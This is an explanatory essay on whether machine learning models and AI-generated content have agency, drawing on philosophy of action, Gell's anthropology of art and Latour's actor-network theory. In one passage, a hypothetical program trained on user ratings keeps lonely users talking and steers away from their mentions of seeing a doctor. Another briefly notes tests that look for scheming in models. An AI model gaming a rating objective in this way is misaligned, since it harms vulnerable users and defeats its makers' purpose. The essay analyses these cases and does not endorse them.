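# Machine learning models and AI-generated content as distributed agency beyond their makers' purposes

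## Agency, artefacts and learning systems

Agency is the capacity to act. Philosophers have usually reserved it for people and sometimes animals, and have treated artefacts (things people make for a purpose) as means by which people act. In recent decades, some sociologists, anthropologists and philosophers of technology have argued that a speed bump, a painting or a computer program can act too, and that many actions belong to several people and things together rather than to any one of them. This shared agency is called distributed agency.

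Machine learning models are a new case in the dispute over agency and artefacts. They are artefacts, but their developers shape their behaviour by training them on data rather than writing it out rule by rule, and have to find out afterwards how the models behave. The text, images and code a model produces sometimes surprise its developers, which makes it tempting to describe the model as an agent with purposes beyond theirs.

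Describing machine learning models and AI-generated content as distributed agency beyond their makers' purposes combines three claims: that artefacts have agency, that this agency is distributed over people and things, and that it goes beyond what the makers intended. Each can be true without the others. A surgical team shares an operation among several people, but the scalpel need not count as an agent. Someone may call a thermostat an agent, although it does exactly what its maker intended. A footbridge that sways in the wind departs from its purpose but has no agency in any interesting sense. An argument for one claim therefore doesn't establish the other two, and much depends on what counts as an agent.

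### Two definitions of an agent

In a broad enough sense, agency is everywhere, even in acid acting on metal. The oldest English use of "agent" in the Oxford English Dictionary comes from an alchemical treatise of 1471, where, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, it meant a force capable of acting on matter.

Philosophers usually define agency much more narrowly. On the standard conception, an agent is a being that can act intentionally, and acting intentionally is tied to acting for a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces this conception to Elizabeth Anscombe's work of 1957 and Donald Davidson's of 1963. A reason here consists of a goal and a belief about how to achieve it. For example, someone who wants to read and believes that the switch will light the room has a reason to press the switch.

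An action can still have results that nobody intended, and such results are not by themselves a reason to posit a second agent. Suppose the person who turns on the light also alerts a burglar she did not suspect was there. Alerting the burglar is something she did, because the same event was intentional under another description, "turning on the light". Similarly, when a program has effects that its developers never considered, the standard conception can count at least some of them as things the developers did unintentionally by releasing it.

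Davidson also supplied a causal theory of intentional action, in which the agent's desires, beliefs and intentions must cause the movement in the right way. He showed why the causation must be of the right kind with the example of a climber who intends to rid himself of another man's weight by loosening his hold on the rope. The intention so unnerves the climber that his hand slips. His intention caused the movement it called for, yet he performed no action. The theory sets a demanding test for a computer system, because something inside the system must correspond to a goal and must produce, by the right route, an output that fits that goal.

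Whether any computer system has desires and beliefs depends on what having them requires. Daniel Dennett holds that people may ascribe such states wherever doing so predicts behaviour well, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no obvious obstacle to intentional agency in machines on that view. Realists require internal states that actually represent the world and the goal. Davidson thought that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires. This requirement seemed to exclude machines in 1982 but no longer does, although a system might meet it and still have no beliefs.

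The standard conception also seems to ask too much of simple organisms. A bacterium swims towards food, and hardly anyone supposes that it has a view about where the food is. In 2009 Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, proposed a minimal definition that does without mental states. An agent, for them, is a distinct system that does something by itself, in an environment, according to a goal or norm. They illustrate each condition with a case that fails it:

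- Individuality requires the system to mark itself off from its surroundings. Gas in a bottle fails, because the bottle sets its limits.
- Interactional asymmetry requires the system to be the active source of what happens between it and the environment. A kitten fails while its mother warms it: the kitten benefits, but the mother does the work.
- Normativity requires the activity to answer to some norm of the system's own. The tremor of a person with Parkinson's disease fails, although it comes from the person's own body.

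A bacterium that swims up a gradient of food passes on all three counts.

The asymmetry condition can be stated mathematically. Let S be the state of the system and E the state of its environment. Under a set of background conditions Q, each changes in a way that depends on both: dS/dt = F(S, E) and dE/dt = G(S, E). Only a further relation, Δp = H(S), where p is some part of Q, identifies the system as the agent. It means that, for a limited time, the system's state changes the terms on which the system and its environment interact. For example, a person who dives off a cliff and one who falls off it obey the same physics on the way down, but the diver's muscles brought about the fall.

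Barandiaran and colleagues are strictest about norms. A bacterium dies if it stops regulating its exchanges with the surrounding water, so it ought to keep regulating them for the sake of its own survival. A designer's judgement that a robot has performed well does not count as a norm of this kind, because the standard belongs to the designer. On this account, people call robots agents only because their parts are mechanically connected and their performance suits an observer.

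### Three kinds of artefactual agency

Very few artefacts satisfy either definition, but people still describe artefacts as agents. Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman distinguished three things people mean by this in *Artefactual agency and artefactual moral agency* (2014), a chapter of Kroes and Verbeek's *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*.

The weakest sense of agency is causal efficacy. A playpen has agency in this sense because it makes a difference to how parents keep a child safe. Actor-network theory draws on this sense when it treats people, artefacts and natural things alike as contributors to an outcome. The problem is that it also covers a pothole, which slows cars down just as a speed bump does. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, reports Powers and Johnson's argument that only the speed bump is an agent, because a designer intended it to slow cars.

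Agency has a second meaning alongside the designer's intention, which is acting on someone's behalf. A traffic light stands in for a police officer, doing a task that the traffic authority has delegated to it. In *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, Tollon calls this surrogate agency and adds the example of a trading platform that buys and sells shares for clients who once had to telephone a broker. Johnson and Noorman accept the usage but insist that it is a metaphor. Tax software produces results like an accountant's, but unlike a human agent, it cannot go back to the client and argue about what the client ought to want. People who delegate a task to it remain responsible for that task.

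The strongest meaning of agency is autonomy, a term that Johnson and Noorman say has two senses. Engineers call a system autonomous when it runs without immediate human control. A refrigerator that holds its temperature overnight is autonomous in this sense, and a learning program that copes with surroundings its programmers did not anticipate is more so. Moral philosophers mean the capacity to choose freely and act for reasons, which makes it sensible to hold someone to a rule. Increasing a machine's engineering autonomy does not give it moral autonomy or bring it closer to deserving blame.

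Tollon accepts the causal and surrogate meanings but would rather drop the word "autonomy". He argues that its engineering sense misdescribes how people actually develop these systems, and that its moral sense brings the free will debate into discussions of machines. His objection has some force, but the engineering sense should be divided further before anyone discards it. In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa distinguishes systems that run through a fixed sequence unattended from those that pursue a goal under changing conditions, or even set goals. A chatbot with canned lines belongs to the first group, while learning systems belong to the second because of how they work.

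### What a model is and how it runs

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. A language model takes in text, split into words and pieces of words called tokens, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Engineers choose the function's layout, but nobody chooses the individual weights. They start as random values, and an automatic procedure called training adjusts them repeatedly.

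The training procedure needs a measure of success, called the training objective. In the main phase of training a language model, the objective is to make the token that came next in the data as probable as possible. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. The penalty is about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. For each weight, the computer works out whether a slight increase or decrease would lower the penalty and adjusts the weight accordingly. It then repeats the process with more text. Developers usually train the model further with other objectives, such as those based on people's ratings of its answers.

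Developers normally freeze the weights once training ends, so the function stays the same and only its input changes. This input, called the prompt, can include a question, a document, or standing instructions from the company that runs the service. To produce an answer, the computer picks one token at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the function again on the longer text. Because of this random selection, called sampling, the same prompt can produce different answers. A "temperature" setting controls how random the selection is. For example, if three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, halving the temperature from its usual value of 1 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one, which gives about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02.

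Developers give a machine a formula, a body of data and some instructions that they hope will serve their purpose, but they do not put the purpose itself into the machine directly. What they train it to do can differ widely from that purpose. For example, a language model may be trained to guess the next word of a web page, which is rarely what people want the model for.

This does not fit easily with Johnson and Noorman's account of delegation. They argued that people delegate tasks to artefacts through well-defined rules and tolerate variation only where they are indifferent to it. The hands of a clock, for example, may be off by milliseconds because nobody notices. But people who ask a language model for a story or a proof care about the variation, because they want something they could not have specified themselves. A surrogate of this kind can now do its job only by producing what the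 person who delegated the task left open, though this does not give the model moral autonomy.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) conclude in *Transforming Agency* that a language model does not meet even the minimal definition of agency. They argue that it lacks individuality, because its own activity neither produces it nor directly affects it, and that it generates no norms or goals. It also partly fails on asymmetry, since it is not the origin and sustained source of its interaction with the world. They describe ChatGPT as "a library-that-talks". The asymmetry objection has weakened most since then, because developers now run models in a loop, adding the result of each step to the next prompt, so one instruction can set off a long series of actions. The other two objections still hold, because the loop does not build the model and somebody else still chose the task.

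Popa starts from the same three conditions but concludes that AI systems can have minimal agency, with norms that come from people. She disagrees with Barandiaran and colleagues only about whether a norm from outside can be a system's own. They accept that human beings act on social norms that did not originate in them, provided that the individual internalises the norm and is affected by success or failure. Training partly meets these requirements, since an error changes the weights. But the developers wrote the formula that defines an error, and once they have frozen the weights, a bad answer has no effect on the model. This is too little for agency on the strict reading, but enough on Popa's for a limited kind that does not include moral agency.

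Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current systems have genuine agency, partly because these systems operate within the rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives. "Pre-programmed" fits the objective, which is a line or two of code, but it describes the behaviour that training produces poorly. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, stress that the large models underlying today's AI agents use generic algorithms to learn from large amounts of data, without pre-programmed rules.

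They also treat agency as a matter of degree, and list seven capacities that a system may have to different degrees: to represent its surroundings, to pursue goals, to attach expected values to its options, to decide, to plan, to learn from results that differ from its expectations, and to do all this without outside control. A sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place on the reef ranks low on these capacities, as does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the plan of a room. Such a profile is more useful than a yes-or-no answer, because two people who disagree about the word "agent" can still agree about a system's profile. It leaves open where the goals come from. Chai and Railton observe that for now people mostly set the ends, while the systems form the sub-goals and plans.

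### Three ways of going beyond a purpose

A system that forms its own plans will eventually do something that nobody planned. The best-known case comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals in the world, by four games to one. Its developers had first trained it to imitate strong human players, then had it play against versions of itself, with victory as the reward. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would almost never have played in such a position. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo had estimated the chance that a human player would choose the move at about one in ten thousand.

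The developers had not foreseen the move, and most of them could not have found it, but it served their purpose of building a program to win at Go. AlphaGo's habit of giving away points when it was ahead also served that purpose. Its objective rewarded a win by half a point as much as a win by twenty, so a safe small lead was worth more than a risky large one. The later program AlphaZero learned without any human games. Chai and Railton note that it played entirely novel moves, and that its play improved as the developers took human input away. AlphaZero had real independence in how it won, but the goal of winning was set for it.

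In other cases the novelty comes from people. Popa uses the example of a program that monitors a user's mental health, picks up warning signs that nobody listed in advance, and advises the user to seek help. If an insurer bought the program and used it to turn away applicants, the insurer's purpose would replace the original one, though the program might run exactly as before, on the same weights. Tollon reports Johnson's distinction between three things behind a computer system's behaviour: the intentions of its designer, the directedness built into the system, and the intentions of its user. In the insurer's case, only the user's intentions have changed. Language models make such changes very easy, since a new prompt is often enough, but someone still chooses the new use.

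In another version of the example, nobody has repurposed the program and its developers still want it to steer people towards help, but during training they scored it on how users rated each conversation. It becomes very good at keeping people talking, and when a user mentions calling a doctor, it reliably changes the subject. Popa generally answers claims that machines set their own goals by saying that these are sub-goals, which serve the designers' higher goals. This explains AlphaGo's 37th move well but not this program's behaviour, because keeping a lonely person online is not a step towards getting that person to a doctor. The behaviour is competent and consistently tends towards an end that the program's makers did not want.

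Competence separates such a case from a breakdown. Johnson and Noorman remark that when the hands of a clock run backwards, people say that it malfunctions and do not credit it with a wish to reverse time. AlphaGo also broke down in its fourth game against Lee, when it played a run of weak moves after an unexpected move by Lee and lost. Those moves departed from the program's purpose without serving another one.

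An artefact can exceed what its makers meant in several ways, but only the pursuit of a different end suggests an aim they did not supply, and even that can be misleading. The talkative program might be pursuing long conversations or high ratings, or it might have picked up a loose habit of avoiding whatever tended to precede a low score. All three could produce the same transcripts, and would lead to different behaviour only in new conditions, such as with a user who rates short conversations highest.

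## How people infer agency from made things

Someone who reads the talkative program's transcripts and concludes that it wants to keep people online is inferring an aim from an artefact's behaviour. People reason this way about many made things, and the anthropologist Alfred Gell built a theory of art on the habit in *Art and Agency* (1998). He asked what art objects do among the people around them, setting aside whether they are beautiful and what they symbolise. For example, the Asmat of New Guinea put designs on their war shields to frighten enemy warriors, though a museum visitor may admire the same designs.

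### From an object to an agent

Gell called an object of this kind an index, a term he took from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. An index is something from which an observer can infer a cause, or another person's intentions or abilities. Smoke is an index of fire, and a smile is an index of friendliness.

Inferring agency from a made thing is what logicians call abduction, which means reasoning from an effect to something that would explain it. For example, if there were a fire, there would be smoke; there is smoke; so there is a fire. This is invalid as a deduction, because both premises could be true and the conclusion false if the smoke came from a smoke machine. People still rely on abduction because they need some way to narrow down the indefinitely many possible explanations for any event.

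Gell was interested only in indexes that people see as the outcome or the instrument of someone's agency. Smoke from a field that farmers are burning qualifies, but smoke from a lightning strike doesn't. A walker who finds a chipped stone on a beach and takes it for a prehistoric handaxe infers that one person made it and another used it. If the walker decides the sea chipped it but puts it on the mantelpiece anyway, the stone becomes an index of the walker's own agency.

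For Gell, an agent is someone who starts a chain of events by an act of mind, will or intention, even if the events that follow are not the intended ones. This is close to the standard conception of agency and seems to rule out objects, yet people treat objects as agents all the time. Gell imagined a girl who would sooner throw her bossy brother out of a lifeboat than her doll. He also admitted that if his Toyota, which his family called Olly, broke down at night far from home, he would blame the car for treachery. He knew this was irrational, but he thought anthropologists should describe the ideas of agency that people live by, including those no philosopher would defend.

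However, Gell did not think such talk was merely a mistake. People cannot perceive another person's intentions directly and recognise an agent only afterwards, from the disturbance the agent has left in the physical world, so agency needs things as much as it needs minds. Gell also used "agent" for a role in a relationship rather than a fixed class of things, and called whoever or whatever the agent affects the "patient". The car is an agent only in relation to the stranded driver, and when the driver kicks it, the driver becomes the agent and the car the patient.

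### Landmines and distributed persons

Gell kept one distinction between people and things. Primary agents are beings with intentions, and secondary agents are the artefacts through which primary agents spread their agency into the world.

Gell's main example is the landmines laid by the soldiers of the Cambodian dictator Pol Pot. The soldiers were morally responsible because they could have acted differently, while a mine explodes automatically when someone treads on it. Gell still thought it was wrong to treat the soldier alone as the agent and the mine as only his tool. A man without mines cannot threaten a path he left weeks ago. The agent who could do that was the soldier together with his mines, which Gell considered as much a part of the soldier's identity as his fingerprints. Gell called this distributed personhood, meaning that a person, as an agent, is present wherever and whenever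 the things that carry his agency take effect, and not only where his body is.

A mine can kill a farmer long after the soldier who laid it has lost interest in the war. The mine outlasts his purpose without acquiring a new one.

### Artist, recipient and prototype

Gell placed three other positions around the index. The artist is whoever people hold responsible for the existence and characteristics of the index. The recipients are those who are affected by it or who cause it to be made. The prototype is whatever it represents. Any of the four can act on any other, or on itself, which gives sixteen combinations.

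Some of these combinations are familiar. Jackson Pollock acted on his canvases, which record his movements as he dripped paint on them, and the Asmat shield acts on the enemy who sees it. Other combinations reverse the usual order. Louis XIV, walking through the gardens of Versailles, was a recipient who was also the agent, because he could see himself as the maker of what many architects and gardeners had made. Chua and Elliott, in *Adventures in the Art Nexus*, their introduction to a volume on Gell's theory, pick out his example of Goya's portrait of the Duke of Wellington, where the prototype, the duke, acted on the artist. Goya had to paint the nose and military dress that the duke actually had, and people would have thought him insane if he had painted a little girl with golden curls. The material can also be the agent. Gell repeats an early report from the Antilles that certain trees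 were believed to send for sorcerers and tell them how to carve their trunks into idols.

"Artist" is therefore a role, and an object's viewers decide who fills it. They may choose a god, or believe that the object made itself.

### An AI-generated picture

Suppose the owner of a café types "an oil painting of a fishing harbour at dawn" into an image generator and prints one of the results for the wall. The generator is a model that developers have trained on a vast number of captioned pictures. Many generators start from random noise and alter it step by step into a picture that fits the words. A customer notices the thick brushstrokes and the cold light, and infers that a painter stood on a quay early in the morning.

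This is the kind of abduction Gell described. He remarked that Van Gogh's brushwork gives an almost palpable sense of the artist's presence. It does so because each stroke is the trace of a hand. The strokes in the café picture only resemble such traces, since nobody moved a brush to make them. Such brushstrokes used to be good evidence of a painter because hardly anything else produced them. An abduction is weaker the more often the effect occurs without the supposed cause, and image generators have made painterly pictures without a painter common.

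The customer is still right that people lie behind the picture. The trouble is that none of them fits the artist's position very well.

The picture exists because the café owner wrote the prompt. She decided what it should show and which of four versions to keep, but very little about how it looks. In Gell's terms she is closest to a patron. He gives the example of the Mogul emperor Shah Jehan's onyx cup, which displays the emperor's power to command skilled craftsmen, although he carved none of it. Her choice of version also resembles the work of Japanese garden designers, who are greatly respected for recognising the right natural boulder. Gell counted this kind of finding as a way of being an artist, in which the object acts on the person. If she had spent a week rewriting the prompt and repainting the boats, more of the picture would depend on her decisions and she would have a better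 claim to be its artist.

The developers built the generator and influenced all its output by choosing its training pictures, but they did not know that this picture would exist and made no decision about it. The strokes look as they do because painters whose work is in the training data once made similar ones. Yet neither those painters nor the photographers whose work was also used did anything to bring this picture about, and usually no one can say which of them contributed what. If the prompt had named a painter, a customer who correctly recognised her style would still be wrong to infer that she made the picture.

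The customer's guess about the harbour may also be wrong, because there may be no such harbour. Gell had already described a similar case with images of gods. An image of a god resembles believers' mental picture of that god, which they formed from other images of it. They believe the god determined how the image looks, but earlier images did. Similarly, earlier pictures of harbours may have shaped the café picture without any one harbour serving as its prototype.

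A customer who learns how the picture came about may say that the AI painted it, and so put the model in the artist's position. An anthropologist can record this judgement using Gell's scheme, but that doesn't make the model a primary agent. In two experiments with 176 and 381 participants, reported in *Mind ascribed to AI and the appreciation of AI-generated art*, Messingschlager and Appel (2023) varied whether viewers believed that an artwork came from an AI or a human artist. Viewers ascribed less agency and less experience (the capacity to sense and feel) to the AI than to the human. Those who ascribed more of either to the artist tended to appreciate the work more, but appreciation didn't differ significantly overall between works attributed to an AI and works attributed to a human. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people infer a different kind of artist depending on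 what they are told than that they dislike AI art.

The inference is weakest for details. The customer may wonder why one of the boats is empty. A painter might have had a reason, or might at least have noticed and left it. In the café picture, the boat may be empty because of the random noise the generator started from and patterns in the training data, and perhaps no one who contributed to the picture ever considered whether it should be. On the standard conception, the owner has unintentionally hung up a picture of an empty boat, but this doesn't explain why the boat is empty. Nor is the empty boat a sign of some further purpose in the model. Nobody planned this detail, and it serves no end that anyone has been able to identify.

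Gell's scheme also has to be extended somewhat to cover this case. For simplicity, he limited his indexes to unique physical objects and left out reproductions, but the owner printed her picture from a file that anyone can copy.

### Objections to Gell

Gell rejected the view of another anthropologist, Howard Morphy, that aesthetic and semantic properties define art objects. Morphy replied that Gell, despite his emphasis on action, diverts attention from human agency by attributing agency to objects. He also argued that the properties Gell left out are the ones that explain how people act by means of art and why it affects them. This second point is fair in the case of the café picture. If the picture moves a customer who grew up beside a harbour, we cannot explain why without saying what harbours mean to him, and a list of agents and patients leaves that out.

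In *Art and agency, a reassessment*, Robert Layton argued that if agents start events by acts of mind or will, as Gell's own definition holds, art objects cannot be agents in themselves and can only extend the agency of their makers or users. He also thought Gell's landmine parallel was misleading, since far fewer Cambodians would have lost limbs if Pol Pot's soldiers had buried pictures of the Mona Lisa. A mine works by its firing mechanism, whatever anyone thinks about who laid it, but a shield frightens only an enemy who sees it and interprets it in a certain way. Layton added that cultural convention shapes this interpretation, even where a picture resembles what it depicts.

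Layton's contrast between the shield and the mine is also useful for computer systems. A generated portrait that fools someone works like the shield, because its effect depends on what the viewer infers. A program that sells shares works more like the mine, because the sale happens regardless of what anyone believes about the program. Gell's account of abduction therefore helps explain the portrait's effect but explains little about the sale.

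Torill Christine Lindstrøm (2015), in *Agency 'in itself'*, objects to finding agency in inanimate things. She argues that the word becomes meaningless once people apply it to everything that moves or affects its surroundings, and she wants a vocabulary that separates agency from mere effect. One of her examples is an archaeologist's argument that the Roman road under Oxford Street in London is still acting, because its line directs the people who walk there. She grants that people in all cultures experience objects as agents, but thinks they are projecting human characteristics onto things, partly because of how their minds and brains work and partly because they depend on things so heavily.

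Gell can answer part of this objection. He did not attribute agency to everything that has effects, since an index has to be something people see as the outcome or instrument of social agency. Lindstrøm's objection is more damaging to the archaeologist Ian Hodder, whom she also discusses. Hodder argues that things have a primary agency of their own because materials interact, change and decay. Gell also doesn't need to deny that people project agency onto things. He conceded that philosophers could go on regarding humans as the only genuine agents, and treated the projection itself as something to study.

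Chua and Elliott suggest a reply to Morphy and Layton. They argue that many readers take the index as only a sign that points back to a person. Gell held that it is also causally part of what it comes from, as an ambassador is a detached fragment of a nation. On this reading, agency runs along a chain of minds, bodies and objects, and people stay in view because the chain leads back to them. Attributing some of that agency to the mine increases the soldier's agency.

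This reply works well when the chain begins with someone's intention. It does not explain the Toyota, because nobody intended the breakdown and the driver only imagines the treachery. Gell's "secondary agency" covers both the real extension of a person's agency through an object and the agency that people imagine an object to have. A model that departs from its makers' purpose is not obviously either. It extends their agency, since they built and released it, but they did not put the departure into it. The landmine example shows how far a purpose can reach through an artefact, but it does not explain how an artefact could come to serve a different purpose.

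### Agency as something people grant

Some sociologists avoid this difficulty by treating all agency as attributed. In *The Matrix of AI Agency*, Anicker, Flaßhoff and Marcinkowski (2024) argue that agency is a social status, a licence to act that people grant, rather than an inherent quality of a system. Researchers can then study empirically the conditions under which people start treating AI systems as agents, instead of asking what agency really is.

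In 2024, Fabian Anicker and Florian Golo Flaßhoff ran an experiment on whether people see ChatGPT as an agent. Participants interacted with the chatbot and then answered a questionnaire about it. *Agents without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) reports that some participants found the chatbot agentic and others did not. The attribution therefore depends on the person as well as on the system. Facts about the system might still settle whether it is an agent, just as facts about a mushroom settle whether it is poisonous even when people disagree.

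Survey results also differ. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 entities, including AI systems, on capacities such as planning and feeling. On average, they placed the AI systems between inanimate objects and ants in agency, and rated ChatGPT as no more capable of pleasure and pain than a rock. The University of Waterloo's *AI conscious most people say yes* describes research in which people who used ChatGPT more were more likely to attribute consciousness to it. Using ChatGPT may lead people to see a mind in it, or people who already see one may use it more. The studies also asked about different things, and someone can call a chatbot conscious without thinking that it feels pain.

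Timaite and Castelle go further than the surveys and argue that agency is not a property of a model, so it makes no sense to measure it or say that it is increasing. They draw on the linguistic anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who describe agency along two dimensions, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility consists of controlling one's behaviour, composing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means that others may praise or blame the agent, regard it as entitled to act, or hold it to a duty.

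Using these as a checklist, Timaite and Castelle examined six influential definitions of an agent from AI and robotics research in the 1990s. All six included control and composition. Only Cristiano Castelfranchi's included anticipation and any element of accountability, namely obligation. The other five treated agency only as a property of an individual system. Timaite and Castelle conclude that AI researchers have long used a concept of agency that leaves out its social half.

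They chose the six definitions as typical examples, so the result does not measure how common the omission was. The omission also counts against the definitions only if accountability is part of agency, which is the point in dispute. An engineer can reply that textbooks use "agent" as a technical term for a system that perceives and acts, without reference to praise or blame. The argument also does not show that flexibility cannot come in degrees. One system can anticipate people's reactions better than another, and researchers can measure the difference, whatever they call it.

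Timaite and Castelle also warn of "agency washing", in which firms use the supposed agency of their products to escape liability. If a company persuades the public that its model is an agent, people may blame the model when something goes wrong and overlook those who built and sold it. Timaite and Castelle want regulators to decide which systems may act, and on what terms, before anyone has to assign blame.

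The incentive Timaite and Castelle describe is plausible, but they present the danger mainly as a forecast, and one of their own examples complicates it. In a 2021 paper, Zachary Kenton and colleagues called language models "agents" but still traced harmful behaviour to a gap between what designers intended and what they implemented, which left people accountable. Timaite and Castelle complain that this use leaves the word "agent" with no meaning. Perhaps it does, but it also means that calling a model an agent does not shift blame from its makers unless one also claims that the model is answerable in their place.

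### Whether an attribution can be mistaken

If agency is nothing more than attribution, it is hard to see how anyone could attribute it wrongly. A shopper might ask a mannequin for directions, get no reply, look again and walk off embarrassed. On a pure attribution view, the mannequin was an agent for the shopper and then stopped being one. But the shopper would say that the first impression was wrong because the mannequin was never an agent.

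Gell's theory allows for this mistake. An abduction is an inference about a cause, and sometimes that cause isn't there, as when there is smoke without fire or a smile is deceptive. The café customer's belief in a painter is false for the same reason, and would still be false if every other customer shared it.

Anicker and colleagues can also allow for some mistakes, because a licence is a social fact and a person can be wrong about who holds one. But the comparison with licences also involves the ability to drive, which an examiner has to find out, even though the community decides who is licensed. If an examiner passes someone who cannot steer, the new driver really does have a licence, but the examiner was still wrong about the driving.

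Timaite and Castelle seem to need the same distinction. They accept that language models are agents for the researchers who test them for deception, because these researchers already treat them as agents. A researcher might tell a model in the prompt that it has a goal, then treat its scheming as a discovery. Timaite and Castelle are right to criticize such a test, because it cannot show that the model had the goal before the researcher supplied it. But they also compare the researchers to the witch-doctors of the Azande, a Central African people, who use divination to uncover a hidden agent. This comparison is a criticism only if there may be no such agent to uncover. Likewise, "agency washing" would be an odd name for the practice if the firm's description became true once enough people accepted it.

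They could reply that these attributions are a problem because of their consequences, or because the people who make them don't follow them through. They ask whether users would blame an AI agent for a failure, expect it to answer for itself, or give it a gift and wait for one in return. They observe that blame seems pointless when a model doesn't keep learning after training. This is a sensible test, but their reason depends on how the model works. If developers made the model keep learning, the case for holding it answerable would change, even before anyone's attitude did.

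It seems better, then, to separate two questions about agency. One is whether people hold something answerable, which is a status they can grant or withdraw. The other is whether it has the capacities that would make this reasonable, which is not up to them. Hong Yu Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, proposes to investigate the second question by examining both a system's architecture and its behaviour. Even by Dennett's test of predictive success, some ascriptions fail. A person who says that the talkative program is after long conversations is committed to predicting that it will seek them even with the user who rates short ones highest. If the program becomes brief with that user, the person was wrong about what it was after, however many people agreed.

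## How action is spread over people, models and data

Many actions have no single actor, though asking whether the talkative program aims for long conversations assumes that the program is the thing that acts. Arielli's *On Vector Agency* repeats the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins's example of an airliner, which the pilots, instruments, checklists and maps fly together. Everyone can agree that the pilots need the checklist, but there is dispute over whether the checklist also acts, and whether it acts in the same sense as the pilots.

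### Actants and delegation

The sociologist Bruno Latour gave the broadest answer. In *Reassembling the Social* (2005), he counted anything that makes a difference to a state of affairs, human or not, as an actor, or "actant". His test is to compare what happens with the thing and without it. Hitting a nail with a hammer is different from hitting it without one, so the hammer is an actant, even though it does not make the carpenter hit the nail. Things can also allow, encourage, suggest or block an action, and Latour wanted researchers to find out which.

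Latour also thought that an action changes when people hand it over to a thing. His example in *Pandora's Hope* (1999) is a speed bump on a university campus. A considerate driver slows down to avoid endangering students. At the bump, drivers slow down to protect their suspension, so the authorities get the speed they wanted even from drivers who aren't thinking about the students. The bump also slows an ambulance, which a police officer would have waved through.

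Delegating writing to a language model can remove evidence of the writer's effort. A man who asks a model for a letter of condolence may get better sentences than his own, but the letter no longer shows the widow that he spent an evening on it, which is part of what she values in such a letter.

Latour called a thing an intermediary if its output follows from its input, and a mediator if it transforms what passes through it. The cable that carries the letter to the printer is normally an intermediary. The model is a mediator, since two people who type the same request can get quite different letters. Calling the model a mediator is more informative than calling it an "actant", a term that also covers the cable, since nothing prints if someone cuts it.

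### Dividing up the parts of an action

In their collection *Distributed Agency* (2017), Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman describe what each party contributes using two dimensions of agency: flexibility (controlling, composing and anticipating) and accountability (being open to praise, blame and obligation). The two need not belong to the same party, and even the components of flexibility can belong to different people. Timaite and Castelle turned these dimensions into a checklist.

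In a simple case, a speechwriter composes a minister's speech and anticipates how the audience will react. The minister controls the delivery, and journalists hold her to the speech's promises. If she replaces the speechwriter with a language model, the model composes the speech and perhaps does some of the anticipating, but she remains accountable. One can describe this change precisely without first deciding whether the model is an agent.

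The division also weakens Timaite and Castelle's complaint that most definitions of an agent leave out accountability. A system that isn't accountable can still take part in an action for which somebody else is. The definitions may then correctly describe part of agency, though not all of it.

Arielli gives an example involving two people, the artist Maurizio Cattelan and the wax sculptor Daniel Druet. Druet made many of the figures in Cattelan's installations, deciding countless details of their anatomy, expression and surface. French courts dismissed his claim to be their author. Arielli concludes that Druet had agency but not authorship, which went to Cattelan because he had conceived and staged the works. An image generator may determine even more of a picture's details than Druet did of a figure's, but it cannot bring a legal claim or be held responsible for the result.

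In both examples, an observer can tell who did what. Druet shaped the ear, and Cattelan decided where the figure would stand. Enfield and Kockelman's scheme is less helpful when two contributions depend on each other from moment to moment.

### From clay to generators

The archaeologist Lambros Malafouris uses the potter at the wheel as a central example in his theory of material engagement. In his account, the clay gives way or resists, the potter's hands adjust to it, and the form emerges from these adjustments. The potter does not impose a finished mental shape on passive clay. Malafouris therefore places agency in the activity that joins maker and material. He thinks it is a mistake to ask how much agency the potter has and how much the clay has, because neither has any apart from the activity.

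That seems too strong, because the potter can decide to make a jug, change her mind or stop working, and the clay can't. Malafouris can reply, correctly, that many of her decisions come to her only through handling the clay. This shows that her intentions depend on the clay, but the clay still has no intentions.

Zheng, Xambó Sedó and Bryan-Kinns (2026), in *Explainable AI through the Lens of Material Agency*, apply the idea of material agency to models that generate sound. Such a model compresses recordings into a latent space, a map with many dimensions in which each point corresponds to a sound. Musicians explored the map by moving a stylus over a tablet and heard the sound change. Most of the map's dimensions have no obvious musical meaning, so players have to learn by practice where sounds are, much as a potter learns how a clay behaves. Zheng and colleagues treat the model as a material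 rather than a co-creator, and think its agency emerges only as artists work with it.

Some generative tools help shape the result as well as responding to the user. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) compares generative AI to clay that shapes itself by anticipating the potter's movements, using the whole history of pottery and perhaps all her earlier pots. It also discusses a "smart" tennis racket that corrects the player's stroke. The player may feel that she is simply playing well, although the racket is intervening at a scale she is not fully aware of. Earlier theories of how tools extend the mind took this feeling of smooth use as a sign that the tool was responding only to its user, but the racket can produce the same feeling while changing the stroke itself.

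They still don't regard the generator as an agent. They call people purposeful and the generator's behaviour merely "purpose-structured", meaning that it has the form of purposeful activity because it comes from data that people produced for their own purposes. A stop sign has derived intentionality, since it means "stop" only because people gave it that meaning. If a program trained on traffic data lays out all the signs for a new town, the program's purpose is derived from its makers, and the layout's purpose is derived from the program. Drivers must then stop at a particular corner for a reason that a traffic engineer could recognise, even if nobody thought about the sign there.

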